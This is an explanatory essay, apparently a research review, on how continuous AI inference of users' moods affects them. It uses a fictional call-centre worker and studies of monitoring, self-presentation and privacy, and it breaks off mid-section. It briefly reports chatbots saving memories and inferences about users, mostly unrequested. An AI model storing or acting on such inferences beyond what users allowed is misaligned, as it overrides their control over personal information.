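# The psychological costs of AI systems that continuously model their users' mental state

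## What it means for a system to model a user's mental state

A computer system models a user's mental state when it repeatedly and automatically infers the person's mood, stress, distress or intentions, keeps the result, and updates it over time. A smartwatch does this from the pulse, call-centre software from the voice, and a chatbot from what people type. A program that labels one product review "negative" without keeping the result does not model anyone's mental state, and neither does a paper diary, which keeps a record but infers nothing.

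Much of the research on such systems is about how accurate they are. Far less is about how being read in this way affects the user, including whether it makes her anxious, changes the feelings the system measures, or leads her to perform for it. That question applies even to a system that makes no errors and leaks no data.

### From signal to action

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Emotion Regulation at Work*, describe the usual design as three stages: sensing, mapping and acting. A finer division is more useful for the user, because she may notice one stage and never learn of the next. The finer stages are signal, features, inferred state, stored record and action.

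The signal can be anything the device picks up, such as written text, a voice, a face on camera, a heartbeat or the rhythm of typing. Much of it requires no effort from the user. Phones and watches can collect data on movement, location and physiology without the user having to answer any questions. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, a review of the research, presents this as an advantage over clinical interviews and questionnaires.

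Software then reduces the signal to features, numbers that summarise it. Lee and colleagues explain that for speech, it cuts the recording into frames of 20 to 30 milliseconds and computes pitch, energy and small irregularities in the voice; strong arousal tends to raise pitch and loudness. For a face, the features can be movements of particular muscles. For a pulse, they are the gaps between beats, whose variability usually falls under stress, and for typing, they include speed and how often someone hits backspace. Software can check written text against a list of emotion words or feed the whole text into a language model.

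A trained model turns the features into an inferred state, such as "angry", "distressed" or a score of 68 out of 100. Developers train it on labelled examples. The labels may come from actors performing emotions, or from volunteers reporting their feelings several times a day, a method called momentary assessment. Developers also put people under stress on purpose. Google's *How we trained Fitbit's Body Response feature to detect stress* mentions a surprise maths test. So when a system outputs "stressed", the word means something like "these readings resemble those of people whom the developers counted as stressed", which differs from what the user would mean by it. The output can also be inconsistent. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) ran three AI models repeatedly over call-centre conversations, and only 31 of 213 measures met their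 standard of reliability.

A system may also store what it learns about a user. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a memory, which is a fact the user stated, from an inference, which is a conclusion that goes beyond it. If a user asks a chatbot to help write an email requesting sick leave, for example, a language model can plausibly infer details about her job, her health and her relationship with her manager that she has not described. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analysed 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had requested fewer than 5 per cent of them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 52 per cent of the ChatGPT memories studied contained psychological information about the user. That category is broad and comes from research on how people attribute mental states to one another, so the figure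 is not the share of memories about distress. Deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

The last step is the action, which may be as slight as displaying a number or suggesting a breathing exercise. It may also be a more careful reply from a chatbot, an alert to a relative, or a low mark in a manager's weekly figures.

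### One user, one week

Ruth is a fictional woman who answers the phone for a broadband company, wears a stress-scoring watch and talks to a chatbot in the evenings. Systems like the ones around her exist.

On Monday, after a bad night and a morning of calls, Ruth sits down to lunch and her watch shows a stress score of 68. Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level*, a page of a watch manual, classes scores from 51 to 75 as medium stress and lists sleep, nutrition and exercise among the things that affect them. Ruth attributes her score to the calls, but the bad night may have contributed just as much.

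On Tuesday a customer shouts at a call-center worker, and her voice rises. The call software extracts features from the recording and adds a poor score to her file, which she does not see. On Wednesday she asks a chatbot for help with a sick-leave email, and the system saves the fact that she has been unwell. On Thursday she writes to the same chatbot that she can't see the point of any of it. The reply includes a helpline number, and the system saves a short note about the exchange, which can affect the chatbot's answers next week.

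On Friday her team leader tells her that her scores have slipped, but can't say which part of which call lowered them. During the meeting she glances at her watch, which reads 81. At the weekend she gets no calls and only the watch scores her, and she now checks it before getting out of bed.

### Who receives the inference, and who can refuse it

Ruth's three systems use much the same chain. They differ in who can see or use the inference (the recipient), whether someone has told her about the modelling (disclosed) or nobody has (covert), whether she sees the result, and whether she can decline.

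| | Stress-scoring watch | Call-centre voice scoring | Chatbot that notes signs of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The wearer, and the provider if she syncs the data | Managers | The provider; a chosen contact if the user opts in |
| Disclosed? | Yes | The recording, yes; the criteria, often not | In public documents |
| Result shown to the user? | Yes, as a score | Sometimes, without reasons | In part |
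| Can the user decline? | Yes, by taking it off | Hardly; some can contest a score | Personal memory, yes; safety uses, no |

The watch is an easy case when people buy it for themselves, but its place in the table depends on who provides it. When an employer provides the same sensor, the data has a different recipient and the wearer is probably less free to refuse. Trust for London's *Data on our minds*, a report on emotion sensing at work, lists earbuds that measure stress among current examples and finds that employers often introduce such devices without consulting staff.

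Call scoring is harder to classify because disclosure can be partial. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers and found that 81.3 per cent of agents in telecoms and finance faced constant voice recording, which typically includes automated sentiment analysis. Agents may know they are recorded without knowing what the software scores. Managers and suppliers usually assure them that it assesses only the technical content of a call, but many of the union representatives Pannini and Benassi interviewed across eight call centres suspected that it might also score tone, and perhaps accent. Their suspicion is plausible, since Deloitte's *Behaviour and emotion analytics to transform your call centre* advertises analysis of "behaviour and emotion on each and every call". There is no evidence, however,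 that these workplaces use that product. Whether the software scores tone may matter a good deal to agents, because representatives also reported that sentiment scores can change the variable part of pay by up to 40 per cent.

A system can score a call without modeling anyone's feelings. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), a news story relaying reporting by *The Guardian*, describes an AI system at the British company that assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and passes the results to managers. The company says the tool supports staff and denies that it makes decisions. It is unclear whether any of these aspects concerns the worker's emotional state, but a worker on the phone to a bereaved client may well assume that some do.

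European Union rules prohibit employers from inferring employees' emotions from biometric data such as the voice. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives the example of tracking the anger of call-centre staff. The ban does not cover inference from written text or a call centre's analysis of its customers' voices, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*.

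A chatbot can model a user in several ways at once, each under different rules. A ChatGPT user can switch off Memory, but OpenAI states that this does not disable limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. These uses presumably include safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alert to a friend that works only for users who have signed up for it. OpenAI has published all of this, so the modelling counts as disclosed, but it is effectively covert for the many users who never read such announcements.

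### Observation effects and other harms

By Sunday, Ruth checks her watch on waking and has started to brighten her voice on difficult calls. On Saturday she typed a sentence to the chatbot and deleted it before sending. These are observation effects, changes in feeling or behaviour that come from being observed, or from believing one is, whatever anyone later does with the data. Ruth has lost nothing else she could point to, since she still has her job and her pay, and no stranger has read her messages.

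Calo's (2010) legal essay *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* divides privacy harm along a similar line. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of being observed, with the anxiety or embarrassment that accompanies it. Objective harm is the unexpected or coerced use of information about a person against her. On Calo's account, harm can occur without any human watching, so the scheme fits machines rather well. Subjective harm depends on what a person believes, so someone who wrongly thinks she is under surveillance can suffer it, while Calo doubts that a peeping Tom who stays hidden does harm. By the same reasoning, modelling that nobody suspects should cause users no anxiety about observation, though the actions it triggers may still harm them. Once people do suspect it, even those whom no system is modelling can become anxious.

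Observation effects are a wider category than Calo's subjective harm because they include changes a person welcomes. If Ruth goes to bed earlier because of Monday's 68, that is also an observation effect.

A leak of her messages, a dismissal over her scores or a growing emotional dependence on the chatbot would be a different kind of harm, because each requires something besides the modeling. Someone would have to steal the messages or expose them by mistake, and a manager would have to decide to dismiss her. Dependence grows out of the conversations themselves and could develop even if the chatbot kept no record of her mood.

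Observation effects are hard to separate from the consequences of being observed, as Calo acknowledges with a comparison from law: assault is the anticipation of battery, and the dislike of being watched is largely fear of what will follow. Ruth's dread on Friday is an observation effect, unlike the pay cut she dreads, but much of that dread might go away if her employer promised never to link scores to pay. Finding that heavily monitored workers are anxious therefore does not show that observation alone made them anxious, and this problem affects a good part of the evidence.

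Three observation effects are candidates for real psychological costs. The plainest is anxiety, whether about being watched or about what the system might conclude.

Reactivity is an observation effect that changes the thing being measured, as when rating one's mood changes the mood. If seeing a high score makes Ruth tense, and the tension raises her next score, the watch has helped cause the higher score. The change can also be for the better, since a reassuring score could calm her.

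In self-presentation, people adjust what they show to influence how an observer sees them. Ruth's bright telephone voice and the deleted sentence are both examples. Summarising earlier research, Krzemińska and colleagues write that people who expect a system to analyse their input may stop responding spontaneously, and they ask whether personalisation to a curated self can still benefit anyone. The user has to make the effort of self-presentation, and the system ends up modelling what the user chose to show.

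### What related situations can show

Very few studies directly test what continuous modelling does to people. Monteiro and colleagues note that earlier work on chatbots had mostly shown that language models can draw intrusive inferences, and had not established how users experience those inferences. Most of the evidence comes from related situations, each of which resembles Ruth's week only in part.

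Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of believing one is observed, because researchers randomly assign who gets an observer. Users of AI systems that model their mental state can hold the same belief, but their setting is mostly different from the laboratory, where participants spend a short session among strangers, with no job at stake and no time to get used to being observed. Experiments in which a device tells people how they feel are closer to the number on Ruth's wrist, but the device tends to give a reading only once or a few times, and the researcher may have made the reading up.

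People who track their own moods often do so for weeks, which is closer to continuous modeling by an AI system. But they volunteered, they may be the only ones who see the data, and many of them have to stop and ask themselves how they feel, which a passive sensor doesn't require. If this self-questioning changes their mood, the result will not apply to a watch that tracks mood passively and that its owner never looks at.

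Monitored employees are watched for long periods, have something at stake, and often cannot decline. But employers have mostly monitored output and conduct, such as calls handled, keys pressed or places visited, and a worker may not mind a record of her typing speed the way she minds a record of her irritation. Firms that monitor heavily may also be harder places to work for other reasons. Interviews and surveys about emotion recognition cover the relevant technology, but some respondents have only imagined living with it.

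Quantitative studies of these kinds often report results as an effect size (d) or a correlation (r). An effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If observed people average 55 on an anxiety scale, unobserved people average 50 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5, and roughly three in ten of the observed people are still calmer than the average unobserved person. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. In an experiment that Krzemińska and colleagues cite, ChatGPT's personality ratings of 226 public figures had correlations of 0.76 to 0.87 with human ratings, which is very close agreement.

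## Why being observed could change how people feel and behave

Ruth has started to brighten her voice on difficult calls, and she checks her watch before she gets out of bed. Several psychological theories could explain these habits, and they imply different remedies. A promise never to link scores to pay should help if Ruth is afraid of her team leader, but not if the problem is that the watch keeps turning her attention onto herself. In that case, she would do better to stop wearing it. The older theories were about audiences, mirrors and neighbours, so applying them to software takes some guesswork.

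### Fear of judgement

Evaluation apprehension is worry about an observer's judgement. A person who believes that someone can assess her anticipates a bad verdict, which makes her tense. The tension makes her more likely to respond in the way she has practised most, which helps with easy tasks and tends to hurt her performance on hard ones.

The idea grew out of a dispute with the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who proposed in 1965 that the mere presence of other people was enough to produce this effect. Cottrell, Sekerak and colleagues tested his proposal in *Social Facilitation of Dominant Responses by the Presence of an Audience* (1968). They had 45 male students practise nonsense words aloud, some once and others up to 25 times, then flashed an unreadable word on a screen and asked each student which word it was. Students tended to guess the words they had practised most, and this tendency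 was nearly twice as strong in front of two attentive spectators as when they were alone. Two blindfolded bystanders, who said they were preparing for a different experiment, made no reliable difference.

So people who could not see the task had little effect. This does not show that the students feared the spectators' opinion. The experiment measured guesses, not anxiety, and Cottrell and colleagues left the reason for the effect to later research. The evidence for Zajonc's view has problems too. Some of it came from cockroaches, which presumably do not worry about evaluation, and FORRT's *Social Facilitation*, a teaching resource, notes that a 2020 replication only partly reproduced the result.

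*Negative Social Evaluation, but Not Mere Social Presence, Elicits Cortisol Responses* (Dickerson, Mycek and Zaldivar, 2008) came closer to measuring distress. The researchers asked 89 students to give a five-minute speech on why they would make a good job applicant. Some spoke to a critical panel, some spoke alone, and some spoke near an assistant who worked at a computer and ignored them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose only in the students who faced the panel. Those students also felt more ashamed and self-conscious than those who spoke alone, although fear rose about equally in all three groups.

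The experimenters told all the students, including those who spoke alone, that they were taping the speech to check that it stayed on topic. Recording for this purpose did not raise cortisol. This matters for Ruth's calls because a recording that affects someone's pay has a very different purpose. If evaluation apprehension is the right explanation, people react to the purpose of a recording, so Ruth should feel calmer once the recipient has no power over her, even if every sensor stays in place. Experiments that compare human and machine observers can test whether people fear a machine's judgment in the same way.

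### Attention turned inward

According to Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund's theory of objective self-awareness (1972), when something reminds a person of herself, she compares herself with a standard of how she ought to be. If she falls short, she feels bad and either tries to change or escapes from the reminder. The University of Dundee research page *The social consequences of the self* lists mirrors, audiences and cameras as typical reminders. The theory doesn't require anyone else to judge her, so if it is right, a watch could upset its wearer even if nobody else ever saw the data.

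Duval and Wicklund expected self-awareness to be unpleasant most of the time, because nearly everyone falls short of some standard. Silvia and Duval (2001) write in *Objective Self-Awareness Theory* that this was the first part of the theory to need revision, because people who meet their standards can enjoy self-awareness. A stress score of 20 might cheer Ruth up, for example.

Later experiments also clarified when people try to change and when they escape. Silvia and Duval describe a series in which researchers told participants that they fell short of a standard by either 10 or 90 per cent, then offered them a task of 2 hours and 10 minutes that was guaranteed to close the gap. People with a small gap worked on the task if they expected steady progress. People with a large gap tended to avoid it, unless they expected to close most of the gap in the first half-hour. By the same logic, Ruth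 would be more likely to keep trying if her stress score dropped after ten minutes of slow breathing, and more likely to stop looking if it stayed high whatever she did. She could also change the standard and decide that 68 is normal for someone who answers phones for a living. Similarly, when the experimenter in another study drew self-focused participants' attention to the standard they had missed, they thought less of it and lowered it.

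Being observed could also lead people to ruminate, going over their distress again and again without getting anywhere. *Self-focused attention and negative affect* (Mor and Winquist, 2002) combined 226 effect sizes and found that people who focused more on themselves tended to feel worse, especially if they ruminated. Attention to one's own feelings was linked mostly to depression and general anxiety, and attention to how one appears to others mostly to social anxiety. If that carries over to mental-state modelling, a watch that only its wearer sees should cause more general anxiety, while a dashboard that a manager sees should cause more social anxiety. But these associations do not show which came first, and unhappiness may lead people to focus on themselves. A more recent meta-analysis, *The relationship between self-reflection and mental health* (He and Gan, 2025), suggests that encouraging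 self-reflection may help with anxiety and depression. The effect of a mental-state score may therefore depend largely on whether it leads the user to reflect or to ruminate.

### Managing what shows

Ruth may brighten her voice simply because she wants something from whoever is listening, without being frightened or even particularly self-absorbed. Goffman (1959), in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, distinguished the expressions a person gives, chiefly in words, from those she gives off, such as tone and manner, which other people take to be involuntary. Observers use the manner to check the words. One crofter's wife in Shetland would listen politely while a guest praised her cooking and note how eagerly he ate it. Some visitors to the islanders' cottages adapted to this sort of scrutiny by putting on a sociable face a long way from the door, because they realised that people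 inside could see them coming.

Software that infers emotion from a voice or a pulse relies, like the crofter's wife in Goffman's Shetland example, on signals that people do not usually control. Someone who knows this may try to control them. Goffman thought the observer would generally keep the advantage, because people are better at detecting faked spontaneity than at producing it. An employee monitored by software has a further disadvantage, because she may not know what it measures. Visitors in Shetland knew where the cottage was, so they knew when to put on a social face. A call-centre agent who can't find out whether the system scores tone, accent or neither has to keep hers on for the whole shift.

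When a job requires people to display certain feelings, doing so is emotional labour. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term in *The Managed Heart* (1983), which drew heavily on the work of flight attendants. She distinguished surface acting, or faking the required feeling, from deep acting, or trying to actually feel it, for instance by imagining that a rude passenger is frightened.

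*On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011), a meta-analysis of 95 studies, reports that surface acting and a clash between required and real feelings were each correlated with signs of poor wellbeing, at 0.39 to 0.48. Deep acting had only a weak link with poor wellbeing, and it went with more satisfied customers. Humphrey (2023), in *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, reached a similar conclusion from 175 studies, finding that emotional labour can harm or benefit workers depending on which kind of acting they do. Some of the causation could run the other way, since exhausted workers may fake more because they have no energy left for anything else. Software that scores only the voice would rate surface and deep acting equally if both sounded warm, even though one may harm the worker far more than the other.

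Self-presentation is more selective than evaluation apprehension, which makes a person tense in general. Someone managing an impression changes the signals she thinks count, in the direction she thinks the recipient wants. If Ruth sounds brighter on scored calls but not on unscored ones, fear alone does not explain it. The main harm to her would then be tiredness, which could build up over months even after the scores stopped frightening her.

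### Losing the room to let go

All this effort would matter less if Ruth could drop the act somewhere. Alan Westin, whose *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) shaped much later thinking about privacy, saw letting people do this as one of privacy's purposes. His later *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (2003) defines privacy as a person's claim to determine what others know about her, including when they obtain the information and how they use it. People often cite Westin for this idea of control, but Austin's *Re-reading Westin* points out that his full account also described four states into which people withdraw (solitude, intimacy, anonymity and reserve), and a continual balancing of withdrawal against the wish to take part in social life. Hacking With Care's *Psychological functions of privacy* (2014) lists emotional release among the functions Westin gave to privacy, along with autonomy,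 self-evaluation and protected communication.

Lost privacy leads to distress through a longer causal chain than the others. If AI systems read Ruth's feelings at work, through a wearable device on her wrist and in her evening chats, she may have an audience wherever she goes. She holds back everywhere and has no outlet for the strain of the day. *Psychological Aspects of Privacy*, an essay from the 1960s, goes further and claims that constant conformity to social roles leads to physical and mental illness. That is a bold claim, and the more recent evidence is mostly self-reported. In *More Than Defense in Daily Experience of Privacy*, Lombardi and Ciceri asked 180 people to describe their experiences of privacy. Defence against social threats was important to the participants, but they also said privacy helped them keep going and develop.

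In *The Words That Can't Be Shared*, Yin and Xiao (2026) interviewed 20 people who write messages and never send them. The participants mostly used the notes app on their phones to write down anger, guilt or longing that they wanted to express, but they feared how the other person would react. If the notes app began to infer its owner's mood, the writer could no longer count on these messages going unread.

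Losing autonomy is a separate harm. Someone who doesn't mind a system knowing that she is sad may still resent having no say in whether it knows. A guaranteed good score should relieve evaluation apprehension (worry about being judged), but it wouldn't relieve this resentment. Being able to switch the system off might relieve it, even if she never did so.

### Taking the device's word for it

People do not always know what they feel. A racing heart after a phone call could mean anger, excitement or too much coffee. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer argued in 1962 that people decide which emotion they are feeling partly from cues in their surroundings. A device can supply such a cue. If Ruth feels vaguely keyed up at lunch and her watch shows a stress score of 68, she may conclude that she is stressed and spend the afternoon feeling and acting that way.

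This mechanism requires a user to see and believe the system's result, but nobody else has to see it. Her feelings should move towards the label even when it is wrong, so researchers have tested the idea by giving people false readings. Real readings are a weaker test. *In Sync* (van Dijk, Westerink and colleagues, 2015) analysed data from 66 people who wore heart sensors during twenty one-minute tasks. Participants who could see their heart rate gave stress ratings that matched it more closely than did the ratings of participants who saw nothing. The display may have made them more aware of their bodies, as van Dijk and colleagues suggest, but people who just copied the display would produce the same result. The display did not raise reported stress overall. When the researchers called it a stress level, though, participants who tend to fear bodily signs of anxiety reported more stress than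 the others.

### How being read could help

Naming a feeling can also weaken it, which psychologists call affect labelling. In a brain-imaging experiment, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues (2007) found that participants showed less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in responding to threats, when they chose a word for the emotion on a pictured face than when they chose a name for the person. Jared Torre and Lieberman (2018) describe affect labelling as implicit regulation, meaning that people feel calmer without trying to calm down.

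Ruth should feel worse if she takes on her watch's label "stressed" as a suggestion, but better if the word names something she already feels, as in affect labelling. Plausibly, a label adds to a vague feeling and relieves a clear one, which would reconcile the two predictions. It may also matter who chooses the word. Participants in laboratory studies usually choose it themselves, whereas the watch chooses it for Ruth, and choosing the word may be what helps.

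The relief is also hard to detect outside the laboratory. In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019) prompted 90 students ten times a day for a week. A third rated positive emotions, a third rated negative ones, and the rest rated states such as thirst and itching. The researchers expected the emotion groups to feel better as the week went on, but the students' emotions did not change. Depressive symptoms declined in all three groups, so naming emotions was probably not the cause. This is decent evidence against a benefit that builds up over days. Each rating may still have brought brief relief, which a trend over a week would not show, and moving a slider beside a ready-made word may not count as putting a feeling into words.

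A machine may also be easier to talk to because it seems less judgemental. People who don't expect to be judged feel less evaluation apprehension and may say more. Yin and Xiao cite earlier work that describes conversational agents as a non-judgemental space for reflection. Westin observed that people confide problems in strangers because the stranger has no authority over them and they will never meet again. A chatbot meets the first condition reasonably well, but it meets the second only if it keeps no record of the conversation. A chatbot that keeps an updated record of its user's distress therefore loses part of what made it easy to confide in.

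The record may comfort Ruth in a different way, by making her feel understood. Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988 that closeness grows when one person reveals something and the other responds with understanding and care. If a chatbot's reply fits Ruth's state without her having to explain it all again, she may feel less alone. A system that keeps getting her wrong is unlikely to give her this comfort, though it could still make her fear being judged.

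### What each theory predicts

The answers below are inferred from the theories, not experimental results. The last column is the least certain. In Cottrell and colleagues' experiment, the effect of spectators lasted through a test of about half an hour, which is limited evidence about a system that someone lives with for years.

| Mechanism | Must the user know of the modelling? | Must she see the result? | Must she fear a recipient? | Does the effect fade? |
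|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation apprehension | Yes, or suspect it | No | Yes | Probably, if no bad verdict follows; each review may revive it |
| Self-focused attention | Yes, unless a score reminds her of herself | No, but a score is a strong reminder | No | Probably, as the reminder grows familiar; less so if she ruminates |
| Self-presentation and emotional labour | Yes, or suspect it | No | No; wanting to please one is enough | The effort may become habit, but tiredness can build up |
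| Lost privacy and autonomy | To feel the loss, yes | No | No, though distrust makes it worse | Probably not while she cannot refuse |
| Taking on the label | Not beforehand | Yes | No | Perhaps, if she stops believing the device |
| Affect labelling | No | Not if she finds the word herself | No | Unclear; no build-up over a week |
| A less judgemental listener | She must believe that no one is judging her | No | No; fear would cancel the benefit | Lasts until she suspects a human reader |
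| Feeling understood | No | She must see a reply that fits | No; fear may spoil it | Unclear |

Covert modelling is a hard case for the table when the user never sees the result. Suppose Ruth's call software does estimate her irritation, but nobody has told her, and the estimate goes into a file that no one acts on. She can't fear a judgment she doesn't know about. Nothing draws her attention to her own feelings, she performs only for her customers, and she has no label to adopt. She also misses the benefits, since she gets no help naming her feelings and no sense of being understood.

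Ruth has lost only her privacy, and she doesn't feel that loss. Westin wrote that people who are "switched on" without their knowledge have lost the right to decide with whom they speak. That may well be true of Ruth, but it concerns her rights, not her state of mind. The theories therefore agree that a perfectly hidden system that takes no action should not change its users' feelings, a prediction researchers could in principle test. If their feelings changed anyway, either the users had learned about the system or psychologists are missing a mechanism.

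Keeping the monitoring secret spares users worry only until they notice a clue. Outside experiments, companies that pay for estimates of people's mental state almost always act on them, and those actions can reveal the monitoring. A team leader might make an oddly specific remark, or a chatbot might turn gentle for no obvious reason. Once Ruth suspects something, she may begin to feel afraid, put on a performance and feel she has lost her privacy, all at the same time. She can't limit these effects because she doesn't know which signals count or who receives them. She may also go back over months of calls and messages that she can no longer change.

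## Experiments on being watched or judged by a machine

A call-centre worker's team leader and her call software can both detect when she loses patience with a customer. To test whether people mind being observed by one more than the other, experimenters give all participants the same task, tell some that a person is observing them and others that a machine is, and compare the groups. Often there is no machine, because only the participants' beliefs have to differ. The results conflict. In some experiments people feel more constrained by an algorithm than by a person, and in others they feel freer and reveal more.

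### Machines that evaluate

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, ran four experiments in which people mostly reacted worse to monitoring by an algorithm than by a person. In one, 157 students joined group video calls and thought up themes for a theme park. Some believed that a research assistant was monitoring and evaluating their work. Others believed that an AI was, though the "AI Technology Feed" on their screens was an account the researchers had created. After three minutes, a message told the students that they were not coming up with enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone, listing attractions for the park. Students with the supposed AI monitor listed 6.1 attractions on average, while those with the human monitor listed 8.4 (d = 0.52). When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 31 per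 cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the other group.

The research assistant had joined the call to deliver the message aloud, while the AI's feed stayed on the call throughout and its message appeared in writing. Either difference could explain the result. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, and this time both monitors appeared as a name on the screen, without video, and sent a written message. The gap was smaller, with participants producing an average of 6.2 ideas under the AI monitor and 7.7 under the human one (d = 0.43). Participants also rated their autonomy, including whether the monitoring made them feel controlled. On a seven-point scale, those with the AI monitor averaged 3.9 and those with the human monitor 4.6 (d = 0.70).

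People who felt less autonomous were more likely to criticise the monitoring, but they did not produce fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek had expected students to hold back effort to regain control, but they concede that the students may instead have felt uneasy or had trouble concentrating. If monitoring hurts performance by distracting people, even a worker who doesn't object to the software could do worse under it.

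Schlund and Zitek found the same pattern in people's memories. They asked 107 people to write about a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. Participants remembered feeling less autonomy under the AI (d = 0.32) and more desire to resist, for instance by gaming the system (d = 0.31). This evidence is weaker, since the two situations could differ in many other ways.

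Schlund and Zitek think this happens because people overestimate how well others can read their intentions. People expect a human observer to see that a silent group is thinking and to make allowances, but they expect an algorithm to take their behaviour out of context. They therefore feel safe only if they behave in ways it cannot misread. One student said she tried to become "like a mannequin" during tests monitored by software that looks for signs of cheating.

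The last of the four experiments comes closest to Ruth's job. It asked 814 people to imagine selling products by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Either an algorithm or a person did the analysis. The purpose was either evaluative, to judge their performance, or developmental, to give them feedback that would help them improve. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

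| | Algorithm, evaluative | Person, evaluative | Algorithm, developmental | Person, developmental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Intention to quit | 5.20 | 4.92 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people expected less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person (d = 0.30). They were also slightly more inclined to quit, though that difference could be due to chance. When the purpose was development, neither difference was reliable, and both favoured the algorithm. Changing the purpose from evaluation to development raised expected autonomy by 0.69 points (d of about 0.6) under the algorithm, but by only 0.18 points under a person. A human coach may still think less of someone whose calls are bad, but when software only offers feedback, there is nobody to form that opinion.

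Schlund and Zitek illustrate the contrast with a smartwatch that fails to count a bicycle ride. A wearer can disregard the error if she is pursuing her own fitness goal, but not if her insurance premium depends on the count.

Even so, expected autonomy stayed below the midpoint of the scale in all four conditions, so the developmental purpose made monitoring easier to accept but still unwelcome. The participants also had no reason to doubt the purpose the researchers gave, whereas call-centre agents whose pay varies with their scores would have plenty. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if a company calls its monitoring developmental and then uses it to evaluate workers.

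### Performing for the machine

People who expect a machine to assess them can try to show the traits they think will earn a good assessment. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) examined this in twelve studies with 13,342 people. Most of the studies were set in job or college applications. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected the AI said they would be more analytical (d = 0.44) and less intuitive (d = 0.43) than those who expected a person. For example, they agreed less with the statement "I would go by what felt good to me". The researchers repeated the study four times with small variations and found effects from 0.22 to 0.72.

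In a larger study, people who did not expect to be assessed rated how analytical their approach was at 5.42 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. AI assessment therefore shifted self-descriptions more than twice as far from the unassessed average as human assessment did. These shifts are small, but they can change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only candidates above 6, about 27 per cent of the participants would qualify under AI assessment but fail under human assessment.

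The effect was smaller where participants had something to gain. Goergen and colleagues offered 1,789 people the chance to join an exclusive research pool and had them rank eight attributes by how well each described them. Participants ranked the analytical attributes slightly higher when they expected an algorithm to judge the ranking (r = 0.11).

The reason appears to be a common belief that AI values analysis and neglects feeling. In the college study, participants thought the AI would give far more weight to analytical qualities than a human assessor would (d = 1.23). Goergen and colleagues then tested whether challenging this belief would change the behaviour. When they asked some participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, those participants described themselves much as people did for a human assessor. In another study, the researchers told participants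 directly that it was a misjudgement to think algorithms could not process emotions, and asked for a reason why an algorithm might focus on them. These participants ranked the analytical attributes even lower than people facing a human assessor did.

People adjust their behaviour towards whatever they think the machine rewards. This matters for mental-state modelling because users of a system that claims to read emotion have reason to think their emotions count. Goergen and colleagues did not test such a system, but their reversed result suggests that its users would try to produce the feelings they think it rewards more than hide their own, for example by sounding warm on a scored call.

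An older experiment fits this account, although its result seems at first to contradict it. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2006), participants took an online interview for a mock job and were told that the interviewer was either a human or a computer. Those who believed it was a human made more expressive displays, but both groups reported the same feelings. Presumably participants saw little point in trying to charm a computer in 2006, whereas someone who has heard that software now scores their tone may see a reason to try.

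Telling people that a human will check the result seems to help only partly. When Goergen and colleagues told participants that an AI would handle the early stages of selection and a human would make the final decision, the participants' self-descriptions fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone. Staff will therefore probably keep performing for an AI to some extent, even if their manager assures them that he has the last word. The twelve studies did not measure whether performing for an AI tires or upsets people.

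People also change their behaviour when a machine is learning from them without judging them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI to play. According to their university, WashU, these participants held out for fair splits more often than the others, even when it cost them money, across five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each.

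The change persisted after the researchers told participants that the training had ended. Kool suggests that a habit had formed, and adds in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the motive is unclear because nobody asked the participants about it. The sums were only a few dollars, and the study concerned fairness rather than mood. Still, if such habits form in a single session, users who switch off a chatbot's memory may not immediately return to the way they wrote before.

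### Machines that people confide in

A different group of experiments found that machines can make people less afraid of judgement. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) recruited 239 adults for a health-screening interview with a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen who asked questions, nodded and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants that she was fully automated, and others that a colleague in another room was controlling her and could see and hear the conversation. Whatever they told participants, a human operator ran some of the interviews and software ran the rest.

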